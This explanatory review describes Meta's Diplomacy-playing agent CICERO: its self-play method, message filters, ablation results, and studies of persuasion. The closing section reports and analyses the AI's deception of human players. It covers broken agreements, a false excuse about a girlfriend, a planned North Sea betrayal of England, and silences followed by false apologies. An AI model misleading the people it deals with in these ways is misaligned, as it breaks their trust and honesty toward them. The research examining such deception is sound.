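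The team's solution relies on the fact that human moves carry traces of the conversations behind them. When two people agree on an attack, the move and its support appear together in the orders, even if nobody can see the messages. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an imitation model without dialogue to predict the joint action of all the players, and kept it as a fixed anchor throughout self-play. They call the method Correlated and Shared piKL, or CoShar piKL. Its update is

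π<sup>Δt</sup>(**a**) ∝ τ(**a**) exp(Σ<sub>i</sub> *Q<sub>i</sub>*<sup>t−1</sup>(*a<sub>i</sub>*) / λ)

where **a** is now the joint action of all seven players and τ(**a**) is the probability that the joint imitation model gives it. With a separate anchor for each player, the update would lose the link between a supporting order and the move it supports.

Computing this exactly is infeasible because 35 actions for each of seven players make more than 10<sup>10</sup> combinations. The team instead approximated it with a single update at each position, using λ = 0.03 and 100 samples. The program then plays an action from the improved policy and continues the game. Meanwhile, training slightly moves the policy network toward the improved policy and the value network toward the scores expected one turn later. Many such small steps during training replace piKL's repeated iterations.

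One test supports the idea that predicting human moves jointly preserves some coordination. An imitation model controlled six players against one agent that used search. The imitation model scored 47% when it predicted the players' moves separately and 52% when it predicted them jointly. CICERO's self-play policy scored 54%.

The researchers also tested four value functions in otherwise comparable agents. Each agent played against six imitation agents with coordinated moves, and in a pool of search agents that acted independently.

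| How the value function learned | Against six coordinating agents | Among independent agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated human play, players modeled separately | 45% | 17% |
| Simulated human play, players modeled jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play with DiL-piKL, the earlier method | 47% | 26% |
| CICERO's self-play method | 55% | 22% |

The standard errors are around 1 percentage point, so neither the 8-point gain over the earlier method nor the 4-point loss is likely to be due to chance. The loss makes sense, because a value function based on players coordinating will be less accurate when they don't. People who can talk do coordinate, so the first column is closer to the game CICERO was built for. But the opponents in that column were programs, because the team considered repeated tests with people impractical, and a score of 55% against six of them suggests they were fairly weak.

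### A language model trained on piKL's results

*DipLLM* tests whether a language model can choose moves as well as CICERO without running a search each turn. It fine-tunes Llama 3 8B, Meta's general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, to write one unit's order at a time, given the orders it has already chosen. This is much easier than choosing every unit's order at once. Against six copies of DipNet, an older imitation agent, the fine-tuned model scored 29.4%, while a version fine-tuned to choose all its orders in one step scored 0.8%.

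The training still depended on piKL, which the researchers used to estimate the value of actions in games played by DipNet. They then trained the language model to favor the better actions. They estimated that this took 1.5% of the data CICERO needed, though they had to infer CICERO's figure from its hardware use.

In games without messages, where neither agent used search, DipLLM scored 23.0% and CICERO 20.8% in a pool of five agents. The standard errors were 0.3 points or less, so DipLLM's small lead is probably real. However, turning off search removes most of CICERO's usual planning and leaves only the policy network it learned through self-play.

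The researchers therefore also played DipLLM, still without search, against six CICERO agents that used search. They report that DipLLM's win rate stayed above 14.3% even as they gave CICERO more search iterations, and that DipLLM took only 10–20% of CICERO's time per turn.

An appendix makes this second result harder to interpret. It lists a 13.1% win rate for DipLLM without search, against an opponent that is CICERO according to the table but DipNet according to the text. CICERO seems more likely, because DipLLM scored 16.7% in those games, far below the 29.4% it scored against DipNet elsewhere. The 16.7% score is still above an equal share of 14.3%, and a win rate slightly below 14.3% doesn't necessarily mean weaker play, since some games end without an outright winner.

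The results give DipLLM a modest advantage in choosing moves against other programs, but they don't test it against people.

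## Message filters and tests of the whole system

Even with an intent to guide it, CICERO's language model often made mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues saw it contradict earlier conversations, mention moves that had never happened and discuss impossible plans. One such message can make CICERO lose an ally. It can also lead to more mistakes, because the model tends to copy the style of its earlier messages. The filters are meant to discard these messages before CICERO sends them.

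### Filtering out nonsense

To train a filter, the team needed examples of bad messages, which they made from human ones in several ways:

- They swapped names, so that "Move to Paris this turn" might become "Move to Picardy this turn."
- They deleted one to three earlier messages from the conversation, so that the reply no longer followed from it.
- They blanked out half of a message's words and had a model that couldn't see the board or the conversation fill the gaps.
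- They had a model with very little context write a whole message, or finish a human one after a word such as "because".

Filling in blanks produces statements that sound plausible but are often false. The team made extra examples this way for numbers and words like "can't", partly because the language model tended to miscount units and territories by one or two.

They then trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from the damaged ones, varying the kind of damage and how much of the game each classifier could see. Each classifier estimates the probability that a candidate message is nonsense, and CICERO discards the message if any estimate is above that classifier's threshold.

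A filter this strict could easily favor bland messages, because a detailed proposal for three units has many more places for an error than "Ok" does. If only bland messages survived, CICERO would rarely say anything absurd, but it would be a useless ally. The team therefore measured how their thresholds affected message length. The median fell by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. A simpler filter, which rejected any message containing a word that the language model considered very unlikely, reduced length and detail more.

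Experts rated 362 messages and judged 96 to be nonsense, and the filter caught 83% of those 96. On the 1,448 messages that the team used to set the thresholds, 24% of which were nonsense, it caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages, so it must have rejected about 55% of the sensible ones. CICERO can tolerate this because it can generate another candidate, though each attempt takes time in a five-minute turn. In live games, the classifiers together rejected 53% of candidates, and none rejected more than 20% by itself.

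Some simple rules catch problems that the classifiers might miss. CICERO can't repeat a message word for word within a turn. It can't start a turn's conversation with a message shorter than 20 characters, or send two messages that short in a row to the same player, because dull messages tend to lead to more dull messages. A list of around 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", blocks talk about things the model has no information on. Other lists block insults, and these needed some care because "Why did you stab me?" is an ordinary question in Diplomacy. In a sample of 1,330 candidate messages from league games, the rule on short messages rejected 10% and the lists of rude language rejected 0.3%.

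### Checking messages against the plan

A message can make sense and still conflict with the intent. To detect this, CICERO uses a model that predicts players' actions from their dialogue. It compares the probability of its own planned action before and after adding the candidate message to the conversation, and rejects the message if the probability falls by more than a small threshold. Suppose CICERO plans to move an army from Munich to Burgundy, and a candidate message tells France that the army will stay in Munich. The message makes the move look less likely, so CICERO discards it.

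Bakhtin and colleagues report that this filter catches 65% of mismatches but also rejects 24% of other messages. The test set of 1,013 messages contained only 20 mismatches, of which the filter caught 13, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The team also chose the threshold using the same messages. The figures imply that about 95% of the rejected messages did not conflict with the intent. An expert who looked through five games that CICERO played against itself reached a similar conclusion but did not consider it a problem, because many of the rejected messages were bad in other ways or "generic waffle".

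This filter checks only CICERO's own orders for the current turn, so it can miss contradictions about other players' orders. In a test game that Meta AI published as an example of the filters' limits, CICERO played Austria and asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice. Italy agreed. CICERO later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice", and Italy, played by one of the paper's authors, pointed out that the move had been CICERO's idea. The nonsense classifiers, some of which take earlier messages as input, were meant to catch this contradiction but missed it.

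The last main filter looks for messages that would hurt CICERO's position, such as one that warns France of an attack. CICERO samples eight candidates and, for each, reruns piKL as if it had already sent that message. This gives a new forecast π<sub>j</sub> of the recipient's actions. The value of a message *m* is then

*V*(*m*) = Σ<sub>a<sub>j</sub></sub> π<sub>j</sub>(*a<sub>j</sub>* | *m*) *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>*)

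where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the action CICERO already plans to play and *u<sub>i</sub>* is CICERO's expected score. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, CICERO drops the worst three and picks at random from the rest. The team set these limits so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. They dropped the worst messages instead of always sending the best one because they wanted to prevent blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

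Suppose CICERO plans to attack France, and its expected score is 0.200 if France suspects nothing but 0.190 if a message leads France to defend. The gap of 0.010 is large enough to trigger the filter, which is most likely to remove messages that reveal the attack. Running piKL also keeps the filter from overrating messages in which CICERO asks for too much.

Across 127 situations, experts compared messages that this filter kept with ones it dropped. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, a modest improvement over the 50% expected by chance.

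### Removing parts in simulated games

To see what each part contributes to winning, Bakhtin and colleagues played one copy of CICERO, or of an altered version, against six agents that choose their moves and intents by imitating strong human players. Each version played 280 games, 40 with each power.

| Version of CICERO | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 32.0% |
| Value function trained only on human games | 25.8% |
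| Sends no messages | 13.7% |
| Sends no messages and ignores incoming ones | 10.8% |
| No nonsense filters | 35.8% |
| No intents and no filters of any kind | 35.5% |
| Full system, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% |

The standard errors are between 1 and 2 percentage points, so the 6-point drop from using the human-only value function is probably real. This supports training the value function through self-play. Against six copies of the full CICERO, the version with the human-only value function scored 8.2%, well below the equal share of 14.3%.

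The results for dialogue are stranger, because CICERO loses more than half its score when it sends no messages, yet removing the filters or the intents seems to do no harm. The researchers explain that the imitation agents respond to how many messages they receive and pay little attention to the content. In human games, players who exchange a lot of friendly messages usually treat each other well, so an imitation agent that receives many messages acts like a friend. Without filters, more messages get through. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since the version that sent more messages gained 18 points even though the messages were no better.

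These games therefore can't show whether intents and filters are worthwhile. A person who receives nonsense may stop cooperating, but these opponents don't react that way, so the results reflect the drawbacks of filtering but miss most of its benefit. The version without intents also had no filters, so the two effects can't be separated. The apparent gains of 3.5 and 3.8 points are small enough to be due to chance.

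When the opponents were copies of CICERO, sending more messages helped little, and the talkative version scored only 15.7%. But the version without intents or filters scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share, so the content of the messages still made no measurable difference. The expert ratings of the messages are better evidence that intents help.

### Coordination and persuasion with people

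The league games offer a more direct test of whether CICERO's conversations helped it coordinate. Bakhtin and colleagues counted the supports that CICERO and other players gave each other for moves the supported player actually made. CICERO averaged 2.6 per game. They calculated that it would have averaged 2.1 with the orders it would have chosen at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, would have averaged 1.6 in the same positions, while the human players averaged 3.5.

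Talking made CICERO's orders fit other players' orders better, though human players' orders fit better still. The comparison leaves the humans' orders as they were in the real games, so it measures how well CICERO adapted its own moves, but not how often it persuaded others to change theirs.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured persuasion directly. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the other places. Unlike the league players, these people knew that some of their opponents were programs. Before each round of negotiation, they entered their planned moves. If another player suggested a different move and it appeared in the person's final orders, the researchers counted the suggestion as successful persuasion. They used CICERO's logged intents as its original plans.

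CICERO won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 places, so copies of CICERO would have won about 14 if every player had been equally good. The result still points to strong play. Whichever power it played, CICERO finished with more supply centers on average than people did. The gap ranged from 0.2 centers as Italy to 6.9 as Austria, though some of these averages come from few games. For example, people played England only five times.

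CICERO persuaded people less often than they persuaded one another, succeeding in 10.9% of attempts compared with 21.1%. A program identified the attempts by translating messages into a formal notation. Because 81% of the persuasion it flagged was correct, errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large. The difference might arise because players who think a suggestion comes from a strong program have good reason to distrust it. The study can't separate that distrust from any weakness in how CICERO argues.

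Wongkamjan and colleagues also report that people could reliably identify CICERO, but the score they give may not show this. By the end of a game, people's guesses had an average *F*-score of 0.81, which combines the share of CICEROs they found with the share of their accusations that were right. Roughly two-thirds of each person's opponents were CICERO, so if the score treats CICERO as the thing to be found, as the description suggests, a player could have reached about 0.8 by accusing everyone.

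The same researchers ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, in which three could send messages and four could not. In some games the three wrote normally, in others only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest the program replaced their messages with random ones from old human games. The best condition added only 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The result agrees with the earlier simulations and has the same limitation, which is that a copy of CICERO may not respond to a good argument as a person would.

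### How honest CICERO was

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled CICERO's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a Reddit question-and-answer session, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that CICERO might change its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie".

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues dispute this. They searched records of CICERO's games and found broken agreements and false statements. As France, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone free of units, then proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024)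 reports that Meta did not contest the findings on deception, but called CICERO "purely a research project".

The design allowed all of these. An intent covered only orders, so nothing required CICERO to be truthful about its reasons or about where it had been. Its promises about moves were supposed to match only its plan at the time, and the value filter discouraged it from announcing a change. The filter held the planned attack fixed and favored messages that made the victim less likely to defend, so it could rate a misleading message above a frank one.

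The case that Park and colleagues consider clearest is harder to explain as a change of plan. *AI Deception* (Park and O'Gara, 2023), a summary of the longer paper, gives the order of the messages. CICERO, playing France, suggested to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England held, and Germany agreed to do it. CICERO then offered England an alliance and promised to support it in the North Sea. When England accepted, CICERO wrote to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

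Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the promise to England after planning the attack with Germany. That order does rule out an honest promise that CICERO dropped when it later found a better move. But CICERO may not have had a single plan throughout, since a separate machine handled each conversation. The plan on the machine writing to England could have included the support, while the plan on the machine writing to Germany did not. The promise could also have been an error that the filters missed, since experts judged 7% of the model's unfiltered messages to be inconsistent with the plan.

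Neither explanation excuses the last message. It presents England's trust as a mistake that Germany can exploit, and CICERO let England keep believing the promise. Still, "premeditated" implies more planning than the system could do. The planner considered messages only through their effect on the current turn's moves, and it could not plan to win England's trust now in order to betray it later. The language model had learned from millions of messages by people who do plan such things, and it could reproduce the wording of a plot that the planner had not devised. Finding out what happened would require knowing the intent behind each message, but Park and colleagues argue from the messages alone.

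Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically producing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. The England case fits that definition well, even if Meta is right that no part of CICERO intended to lie.

CICERO could also mislead people by saying nothing. In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra recalls that when CICERO planned to betray or annoy a player, it often stopped writing to them. It generated messages that were honest about its plan, and the filter rejected them all as bad for its position. On the next turn, it often opened with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and claimed that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, at least the first time.

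The published value filter can't cause this silence by itself, because it drops only three of eight candidate messages. Other filters may have removed the rest, or Zijlstra may be describing a different version. The apology is easier to explain, since people often apologize after a silence.

To estimate how common this behavior was, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a detector to search their 24 games for messages in which a player committed to a move that then didn't appear in the final orders. They found these broken commitments in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. CICERO was more honest on this measure, but only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real (a precision of 0.51), and it missed 29% of the real ones. CICERO also wrote nearly twice as many messages per player, so harmless chatter may have lowered its rate.

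The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of CICERO's messages to them as lies, against 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicions are poor evidence, though, since they correctly spotted only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another. The detector compares promised moves with final orders, so it would not count CICERO's silences or false apologies.
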